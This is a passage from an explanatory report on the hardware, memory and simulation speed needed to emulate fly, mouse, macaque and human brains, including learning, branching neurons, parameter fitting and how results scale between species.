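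The choice of software affected run time more than learning did in this test. CoreNEURON, a widely used alternative to Arbor, took 51.49 seconds to run the one-compartment network with fixed synapses. That is 16 times as long as Arbor took with fixed synapses and more than four times as long as Arbor took with STDP.

Learning also takes memory. A simple form of STDP can change the weights that the computer already stores, but it prevents the computer from saving memory by regenerating synapses from a seed. Storing the synapses instead would multiply the memory used in *CerebroSim*'s small test by 4.6.

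More realistic learning rules need several numbers per synapse. Luboeinski and colleagues also ran a model of lasting memories in which each synapse has a fast-changing strength, a slow-changing strength and a calcium level. At 4 bytes each, these would raise the lean estimate from 8 bytes per synapse to 16. *Large-Scale Simulations of Plastic Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes another rule with several variables per synapse. The paper's largest network with this rule had 20,000 neurons and 51 million synapses, about a sixth as many synapses as the standard test network of 77,000 neurons.

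Simpler learning rules have run on larger networks. In *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013), a network of 3.2 billion synapses with STDP ran on 128 processor cores. Simulating one second took 10 seconds for each spike per second of average firing rate, or 50 seconds at 5 spikes per second. A mouse brain has about 69 times as many synapses, so it would need around 8,800 cores at the same load per core, a modest number for a supercomputer. But Senk and colleagues write that researchers still cannot study plasticity in models much larger than the 77,000-neuron network. This is probably because plasticity can take hours, and at 50 times slower than real time, each hour would take 50 hours to simulate.

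Brains also grow new synapses and remove old ones. In *Growth rules for the repair of Asynchronous Irregular neuronal networks*, modellers had to pause the simulation repeatedly to change the wiring. A cluster took seven days to simulate about 20,000 seconds, which is 30 times slower than real time. The repair they modelled takes months in an animal, so they made the synapses grow faster. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) shows that a GPU simulator can rewire networks efficiently, but warns that the overhead may be too high for some large models that also use STDP.

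### Simulating a day of life

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran 32 times slower than real time. At that speed, simulating one day of a mouse's life would take 32 days and about 112 million node-hours, and simulating a two-year life would take 64 years. Simulating the whole brain on the same nodes would take a little over four minutes per simulated second, or more than eight months per simulated day.

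Some memories can only be studied by simulating hours of brain activity. Zenke and Gerstner note that experimenters often follow brain tissue for 24 hours or more to check that a memory is stable. In the memory model of Luboeinski and colleagues, the fast part of a synapse's strength fades with a time constant of about 11 minutes, and the slow part takes about an hour to build up. They tested whether a network of 2,000 neurons could recall a pattern eight hours after learning it.

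Once the network had learned the pattern, the researchers stopped calculating spikes and calcium and advanced only the slow processes, using much longer time steps. The eight-hour test therefore needed just 10 to 20% more steps than a ten-second one. This works when nothing important happens between learning and recall. A mouse's brain stays active all day, even in sleep, so a simulation of its daily life could not skip the spikes.

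Schöfmann and colleagues say that modellers want simulations to run 100 times faster than real time, so that they can cover long periods and quickly try out changes to a model. At that speed, simulating a day would take 14.4 minutes. Senk and colleagues point out that researchers often need the result of one simulation to decide what to try next, so running many simulations at once is not always a substitute for faster ones.

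In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues ran the 77,000-neuron network 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore chips, at which speed a day of activity would take about an hour. This is a record for the full network, but its synapses were fixed and it has only about a thousandth as many neurons as a mouse's brain. The speed depends on keeping everything in the chips' own memory, which is about 0.9 GB per chip. The synapses take 2.1 GB at 7 bytes per synapse, and the network needs at least four chips to fit. Using eight chips reduced the speed to 15.6 times faster than real time, because the spikes had to travel between more chips. The next largest standard models have at least ten times as many neurons.

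Zenke and Gerstner explain why adding processors eventually stops helping. For one common way of exchanging spikes, they model the run time $T$ on $n$ processor cores as

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{n} + \beta\,\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + \gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the time one core would need for all the calculation, $\beta$ is the delay of each round of messages and $\gamma$ reflects the amount of data exchanged. More cores reduce the first term but increase the other two. In their tests with networks of up to 25,000 neurons, they found it difficult to run much more than ten times faster than real time.

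Hardware has improved since then, but delays still limit simulation speed. At 100 times real time, a computer has one microsecond to complete each 0.1 ms step. Senk and colleagues give the delay of a modern network link as about 0.5 microseconds, half of that. On a GPU, starting a piece of work takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one leading simulator does this four times per step. Those 10 microseconds alone limit it to about ten times real time. Senk and colleagues think that FPGAs built with smaller transistors could reach 100 times real time.

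BrainScaleS, an analogue system that represents each neuron with its own physical circuit, runs 10,000 times faster than real time. So far, only a reduced version of the 77,000-neuron network fits on it. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, holds 131,072 synapses per chip, so a mouse brain would need about 1.7 million chips.

### Neurons with branches

Based on the operation counts used earlier, a neuron with one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes about 20 times as much arithmetic as an LIF neuron. Five compartments take about 100 times as much, and 300 take about 6,000 times as much.

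The Arbor timings rise much more slowly with fixed synapses. A neuron with 45 compartments took only 1.4 times as long as one with a single compartment, and one with 1,625 compartments took 13 times as long. The single compartment already used Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and the added branches had only a leak current, which takes little computation. Branches with their own active channels would take longer. Part of the running time also stayed the same because the computer had to deliver the same spikes however many branches the neurons had.

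The number of compartments a faithful model needs is therefore one of the most important unknowns. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations to capture how the branches and cell body affect each other, but that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. With five compartments per neuron, simulating the neurons of a mouse brain in real time would need $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, a macaque's $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ and a human's $4.3 \times 10^{17}$. CerebroSim sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s using most of the world's fastest supercomputer. The mouse simulation would need about 1.5% of that rate, the macaque about 1.3 times and the human about 18 times.

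A 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London is often cited as evidence that point neurons are too simple. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. Accurate prediction required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which help the neuron's branches amplify inputs that arrive together, one hidden layer was enough.

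This result shows that the branches can process a neuron's inputs in complicated ways. But it measures how hard the neuron is for a standard artificial network to imitate, not how much computing a brain simulation needs. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with a design better suited to the task, which had about 8,000 adjustable parameters instead of the earlier network's millions. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, this design needs about 16,000 operations per millisecond, roughly three times as many as five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and a nineteenth as many as 300.

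Both studies imitated a model neuron rather than a living one, and neither tested whether a network needs this complexity to behave correctly. The Allen Institute's visual cortex model had similar firing rates with and without branches, so the multiplier may be 1 for some purposes.

### Neuromodulators and glia

Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through tissue and change how many neurons respond. Glia are non-neuronal brain cells that clear away neurotransmitters and can influence synapses, among other functions. Zanichelli and colleagues leave both out of their hardware estimates and say their importance for emulation is poorly understood. No one seems to have published timings of a brain-scale network with and without either of them.

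Any single multiplier for neuromodulators would be arbitrary, because nobody knows what spatial resolution is necessary. If one dopamine level is enough for each brain region, the extra work is negligible. A finer simulation could divide a mouse's brain into about 440 million cubes, each 10 micrometres wide (about the size of a cell body), and track ten chemicals as they spread. With 100 updates per second and ten operations to update each chemical in each cube, this would take roughly $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, almost as much as the event-driven LIF model of the whole brain. Cubes one micrometre wide would be 1,000 times as numerous, and a simple method of calculating diffusion would need steps 100 times shorter, so the work would grow 100,000-fold. The multiplier for the whole simulation could therefore be anything from 1 to nearly 100,000.

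The computation needed for glia is even harder to estimate. The human brain has roughly as many glial cells as neurons, and many of their signals last for seconds, so a simple model could update them rarely and add little work. However, one astrocyte, a star-shaped glial cell, can touch more than 100,000 synapses. If it affected each one differently, the computer would have to store at least one more number per synapse, which would raise the lean memory estimate by half. Neither estimate is defensible without measurements of how glia affect individual synapses.

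### Finding the parameters

All these multipliers apply to running a model whose parameters are already known. Fitting, or adjusting the unknown parameters until the model matches measurements, can require a very large number of runs. Its cost, measured in seconds of ordinary simulation, is

$$C_{\text{fit}} = R \times T \times g$$

where $R$ is the number of trial runs, $T$ is how many seconds each one simulates, and $g$ is the extra work per run needed to find out how to improve the parameters.

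Some methods keep $g$ at 1 but need a large $R$. A genetic algorithm, for example, runs many variants of a model, keeps the best and combines them to make new ones. Researchers have used this to fit large collections of single-neuron models. Applying it to whole networks takes much more compute. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity. Trying 1,000 variants one after another would take more than 16 years. A simpler model of one human hemisphere takes about 200 core-hours for ten seconds, so 1,000 variants would take 11 days on its 768-core machine.

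Gradient descent, which is used to train AI systems and the fly visual model, reduces the number of runs needed to fit many parameters. It works backwards through a run to find how each parameter affects the error, which usually takes a few times the arithmetic of the run, however many parameters there are. Testing the fly model's 734 parameters one at a time would take 735 runs per improvement.

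Working backwards requires the state of every neuron at every step. For an LIF model of the mouse brain, saving two 4-byte numbers for each of 70 million neurons 10,000 times per second takes 5.6 TB per simulated second. This is as much memory as the model's synapses take at 25 bytes each. The computer can save fewer states and recalculate the rest, but this takes more time.

Jaxley, a simulator by Michael Deistler and colleagues, applies this method to branching neurons on GPUs. They used it to train a network of such neurons with 100,000 parameters to recognise images. In 2022, Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass trained a point-neuron version of the Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex model to perform five visual tasks. It had about 52,000 neurons, less than 0.1% of the number in a mouse's brain. These projects show that the method works for biologically detailed networks,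 but we can't use them to reliably predict how much compute it would take to fit a whole brain.

Training the fly visual model took about 792,000 simulated seconds. If the backward calculation triples the compute needed for each run, training used as much compute as about 2.4 million seconds of ordinary simulation. A larger brain has more types of neuron and might need more training, though nobody knows how the number of runs would grow.

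Modellers can avoid much of this computing by fitting single neurons or a much smaller network first, as the mouse cortex and Digital Brain teams did. They could also estimate parameters from anatomy. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence from mouse cortex that a synapse's size predicts its strength, so modellers might not have to fit every synapse to activity. They conclude that no one can yet give a reliable general estimate of how much computing fitting requires. They also warn that many different sets of parameters often fit recordings of natural activity equally well. In that case, more computing would not identify the right set, and experimenters would have to stimulate chosen neurons and record the effects.

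### Applying the multipliers to each brain

The table shows how much slower point-neuron models would become on hardware that can hold them. Except in the last row, the numbers are real-time factors, or the number of days needed to simulate one day.

| | Fly | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for point neurons | One gaming card | About 87 GPUs | About 7,900 GPUs | 14,012 GPUs |
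| Point neurons, fixed synapses | 0.7 | about 35 | about 35 | 65–119 |
| Point neurons with STDP | 1.4–2.8 | 70–140 | 70–140 | 130–480 |
| Hundreds of compartments, fixed synapses, on Fugaku | about 16 | about 250 | up to 23,000 | up to 310,000 |
| Fitting the point-neuron model | 19 days | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 5–9 years |

Only the first fly figure and the 65 to 119 for the human-sized Digital Brain are measurements, and the Digital Brain had fewer synapses than a real brain. The mouse and macaque figures assume that each GPU delivers spikes as quickly as in the macaque visual cortex model, and that communication takes no larger a share of the time. The STDP row uses a multiplier of two to four. The fitting row assumes the same number of simulated seconds as the fly visual model, and that working backwards triples the compute. The fourth row scales up the mouse cortex run in proportion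 to the number of neurons, except for the fly figure, which assumes one neuron per core on about 2,900 nodes. This row probably overestimates the compute needed for macaque and human brains, because most of their neurons are small cerebellar cells with few branches.

With learning added, a gaming card can't simulate the fly in real time, but a faster card or several cards probably could. With hundreds of compartments per neuron, the model would need part of a supercomputer and would still run about 16 times slower than real time. Only the simplest fly simulations come near the speed modellers want. With 1 ms steps and very little activity, the Loihi 2 chips ran the sugar test about 80 times faster than real time.

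A mouse brain of point neurons with learning synapses would still fit in a modest cluster's memory, but the simulation would be too slow, taking two to five months to cover one day of learning. A macaque simulation would also be too slow on a much larger machine, and with hundreds of compartments per neuron, one simulated second could take more than six hours.

Simulating a human brain is already too slow with point neurons and fixed synapses. If the highest synapse count, $10^{15}$, is right, adding learning would also require more memory than LineShine has. At 16 bytes per synapse, it would take 16 PB, and the whole machine has about 13 PB. In a model with hundreds of compartments per neuron and only $10^{14}$ synapses, the synapses would need about 10 PB at 100 bytes each, more than twice the memory of the Fugaku nodes used for the mouse cortex. Even with enough memory, simulating one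 second at Fugaku's speed could take three and a half days, and simulating one day could take more than 800 years.

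## Does success with a smaller brain show that a larger one will run?

Many of the estimates for macaque and human brains come from scaling up results for smaller ones. Under the plan for whole brain emulation, researchers would likewise use small animals to find out which details a model needs, then multiply by the number of neurons and synapses to estimate the compute for a human brain. This works only if a synapse takes about as much compute to simulate in a large brain as in a small one, both brains need the same level of detail, and communication between chips stays fast enough as the machine grows. Existing runs support the first assumption fairly well. There is much less evidence for the second, and an error there would change the estimates most.

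### The milestones

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into two phases. In the first, researchers develop ways to scan and model pieces of brain, and settle how much detail a model needs. The second begins once an automated system can turn a tissue sample into a running model. Researchers apply the system first to a very simple animal such as a worm, then to a snail or an insect, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human.

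The insect milestone requires an emulation that can learn, and if researchers train the animal before scanning it, they can check whether the emulation remembers the training. An emulated mouse would show that the methods can handle a mammal's anatomy, and a larger mammal would show how well they preserve individuality, memory and skills. No fly model has reached the insect milestone. Asis's model learned to avoid an odour, but it learned this in simulation, which doesn't show that a connectome preserves what a living fly has learned.

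Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar plan, which they call a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which details matter. They would also learn rules for predicting what a neuron does from its structure, then apply those rules to mammals, whose neurons they cannot all record. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported that scientists thought full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains were possible in three to eight years, and a human one in a few decades.

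The steps between animals are uneven. A macaque's brain has about 90 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and a human's has about 13 times as many as a macaque's. From fly to mouse, the number of neurons grows 500-fold and the number of connections the computer has to handle grows about 15,000-fold. This step also involves the largest change in anatomy, because it goes from an insect to a mammal. The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate, so its brain is anatomically closer to a mouse's than a fly's is, but it has no more neurons than a fly's.

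### Cost per neuron and per synapse

Sandberg and Bostrom scaled the compute needed by the number of synapses, using estimates that a macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human and a mouse 0.1%. They calculated that computers could run a macaque emulation three to five years before a human one at the same level of detail, and a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before.

With the newer counts, a mouse has between 0.02% and 0.2% of a human's synapses, and a macaque has between 2% and 20%. Their figures for both animals fall within these ranges, which are wide because the human total is so uncertain.

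Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much worse estimate. The fly model needs 0.12 GB for its connections, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so the estimate is about 75 TB. An LIF model of the human brain actually needs 800 to 8,000 TB, because each human neuron has far more synapses than a fly neuron.

Memory per synapse has stayed fairly constant across very different networks of point neurons. It was about 16 bytes in IBM's cat-scale network, and at most 25 to 27 bytes in the networks of Golosio and colleagues and *CerebroSim*. So for simple models, it is reasonable to estimate the memory needed to simulate a larger brain by multiplying its number of synapses by the memory per synapse.

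The compute needed to simulate a detailed neuron varies much more. The cerebellum has both tiny granule cells and very large Purkinje cells, so a simulation of the cortex is a poor basis for estimating the compute the cerebellum needs.

### Does a larger brain need the same detail?

Some results probably carry over between species. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley based their equations for the spike on experiments with the giant axon of a squid, and modellers still use equations of the same form for mammalian neurons. The values in the equations have to be worked out again, so modellers must find out which ion channels each type of mammalian neuron has and fit their strengths to recordings.

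Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brains have scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most small-scale events. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, but they have no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid. If brains have scale separation at the level of whole neurons, a model can ignore each neuron's branches and chemistry. Researchers could test this by simulating one small brain at several levels of detail and seeing at which level the results start to differ. An early example is the Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex model, whose two versions had similar firing rates.

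Experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected an emulation to need something between spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of a neuron. This is a very wide range. The roadmap gives these requirements for a human brain in real time:

| Level of detail | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 |
| Electrical activity in about one compartment per synapse | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
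| The same, with concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{25}$ | 1,000,000 |

Moving from spiking neurons to detailed electrical activity barely changes the memory needed but multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000. Memory is the main limit for today's large point-neuron models, but arithmetic could become the main limit if experiments showed that the neurons' branches matter. The world's fastest computer reaches about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s on dense arithmetic, about 4,500 times too slow for the middle row.

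Sandberg and Bostrom were not very worried about errors in their estimates, because they expected computers to become ten times faster about every five years. So far that has been nearly right. The fastest computer reached about 1 petaFLOP/s in 2008 and 2.2 exaFLOP/s in 2026, a factor of ten every 5.4 years. But the workshop's range spans a factor of ten million, and computers would take 38 years to improve that much at the same rate, if the growth continues at all.

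Mineault gives a reason to doubt that results from a fly model will hold for a mammal. Fly brains are very similar from one individual to the next, and their wiring determines much of what they do. For example, the neurons of the fly's compass form a physical ring, and their connections make activity move around the ring as the fly turns. Learning has a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. A fly model with fixed synapses might therefore pass most of its tests, and modellers might then leave out plasticity that a mouse model needs.

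This objection is serious for a model that has to run for hours or days. It is weaker for a few seconds of activity, because much of what an adult mouse has learned is probably stored in its synapses already, and a good enough map would include it. Flies also learn, so researchers can use them to study plasticity if they choose tasks that require it.

However, learned wiring would make a mammal's brain harder to simulate in another way. If each mouse's connections depend on its experience, no general rule can regenerate them, so the computer has to store every synapse.

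A failed simulation of a small brain can be more informative than a successful one. If a fly model doesn't work without electrical synapses, modellers have a good reason to include them in a mouse model, since mice have them too. If the fly model works without some detail, the mouse model might still need it. For example, the branches of large cortical neurons can amplify inputs that arrive together, and no experiment on a fly can show whether a cortex works without this amplification.

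Even for small animals, the recordings may be too slow to settle how much detail is necessary. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on recordings from a zebrafish larva, a model receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings measure each neuron about once per second, but a neuron can fire many times in a second, so a model could get a good score with the wrong spike timing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

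### Does communication scale?

A fly brain simulation is a poor test of communication between chips, because the whole brain fits on one device. Large networks with crude wiring are a better test. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that well-written simulations tended to speed up in proportion to the number of processors, although they also called communication a major bottleneck. One of their examples, a network of 22 million six-compartment neurons, sped up proportionally up to 4,096 processors but had a 23% overhead at 8,192.

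Today's simulations use far more processors, and the efficiency losses are still fairly modest. Even in CerebroSim's half-brain test, where the network grew along with the machine, efficiency was 71%. That loss matters much less than the uncertainty about how much detail a simulation needs, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of thousands or millions.

Nobody has run a network that is both as large as a human brain and as detailed as the mouse cortex model. Researchers have mostly studied detail in small networks and communication in simple networks. Anyone who combines the results assumes that size and detail don't affect each other.

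The difficulties of simulating detailed neurons and measured wiring could make each other worse. Detailed neurons need more nodes, which spreads each neuron's targets over more of the machine, and measured wiring is harder to divide evenly among those nodes.

They could also partly cancel out. A branching neuron takes much more computing per spike than a point neuron, so communication could take a smaller share of the time.

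### A macaque brain on Fugaku

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the results suggest a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with about 6 billion neurons, can fit on the full Fugaku supercomputer. He added that very detailed simulations of larger brains may be possible sooner than people expected.

A rough calculation supports him. Dividing a macaque's brain among Fugaku's 158,976 nodes would put about 40,000 neurons on each node. With an average of 3,100 synapses per neuron and 100 bytes per synapse, the synapses would take 12.5 GB of each node's 32 GB. With an average of 9,500 synapses per neuron, the highest figure considered earlier, they would take 38 GB and the model would no longer fit.

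Fitting in memory is much easier than running at a useful speed. At roughly six hours per simulated second, the model might be fast enough to study how the cortex responds to a flash of light, but it would be far too slow to study how a monkey learns a task.

Arkhipov's claim is about technical feasibility, and he warns that a simulation can run and still leave things out or get them wrong. A macaque model built the same way as the mouse cortex model would share its omissions, such as plasticity. Arkhipov says making such models realistic will take much more experimental data and model building.

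### Is the main barrier data or hardware?

Arkhipov also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which describes the shortage of data as "a more fundamental limitation" than memory or the links between chips.

The best example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Schons points out that one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but there is still no really good model of it. Schons concludes that the central challenge is getting the data needed to set the neurons' parameters correctly.

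Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that a modest cluster could already simulate a fly's brain, even with multi-compartment neurons. Eighteen years later, hardware is much better, but no one has yet emulated a fly's brain.

These examples show that enough computing power doesn't guarantee a good model, but not that present computers are powerful enough to simulate a mouse or human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs.

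Both of their statements can be true. The hardware estimates vary so much because the data are missing. If experiments show that point neurons are enough, many institutions already have a cluster that could hold a model of a mouse brain. If they show that every neuron must be modeled with hundreds of compartments and some chemistry, hardware could become the main barrier just as the data arrive. The fact that data is the bottleneck now therefore doesn't mean that the hardware problem is solved.

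In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power to be one of the two most likely obstacles, along with money for large scanning facilities. They reasoned that if computing power came last, people would see emulations of more and more complex animals as computers improved, and would have time to prepare for a human one. If the understanding of neurons came last, computers would already be powerful enough, and researchers could move quickly from simple animals to complex ones.

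Computers that can run point-neuron models of the mouse brain already exist. Researchers would still need a mouse connectome, which Schons thinks they could now produce in about five years for $100 million.

### Checking a model of a mammal

Even with a complete connectome, researchers could not compare a simulated mouse brain with the activity of a whole real one. The largest optical recordings cover about a million neurons roughly 20 times per second, or about 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. These rates are about 700 and 860,000 times higher than those of the largest current recordings.

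Brain tissue scatters light, so faster cameras alone wouldn't solve this. Three-photon microscopy, one of the methods that can image deepest, reaches only 1 to 1.3 mm into the brain and heats the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

Their answer is to predict what a neuron does from its structure. They cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Because the result comes from a mammal, it is stronger evidence than a similar result in a fly would be. It suggests that researchers could measure a sample of synapses, work out the rule and apply it to every synapse in a map. Doing so would not raise the lean memory estimate of 8 bytes per synapse,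 which already includes a number for the strength.

But a synapse's strength is only one of the unknowns. Its size doesn't by itself show how it will change with learning, which ion channels the neuron has or how dopamine affects the neuron. The Allen Institute warns that scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do, even with vastly more computing power.

Partial recordings are still useful for finding mistakes. If a model makes bad predictions for a million recorded neurons in the cortex, it is wrong, whatever the other 69 million do. Good predictions are less conclusive, because the model could still be wrong about deeper regions that the microscope cannot reach.

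### What each brain can test

In this table, "present estimates" are those for point neurons with fixed synapses, which are the lowest.

| Brain | Hardware question tested | Question left untested | Result that would show present estimates to be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Can one ordinary computer run a measured connectome in real time? | How much detail does a faithful model need? | Point neurons fail to match recorded spikes even after fitting, but branching neurons succeed |
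| Mouse | Can a supercomputer divide 9 million branching neurons among 145,728 nodes? | How fast would measured wiring, learning synapses and a cerebellum run? | A measured cortex runs many times slower than a generated one of the same size, or realistic learning needs many more numbers per synapse |
| Macaque | Can 32 GPUs exchange spikes between patches of cortex at natural synapse density? | Can thousands of GPUs do the same for a whole brain? | Communication takes a much larger share of the time when simulated neurons replace the model's random inputs |
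| Human | Can a supercomputer hold 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and deliver their spikes? | How long does one simulated second take, and does the activity resemble a real brain's? | The true number of synapses is near $10^{15}$, or work on a smaller mammal shows that neurons need many compartments |
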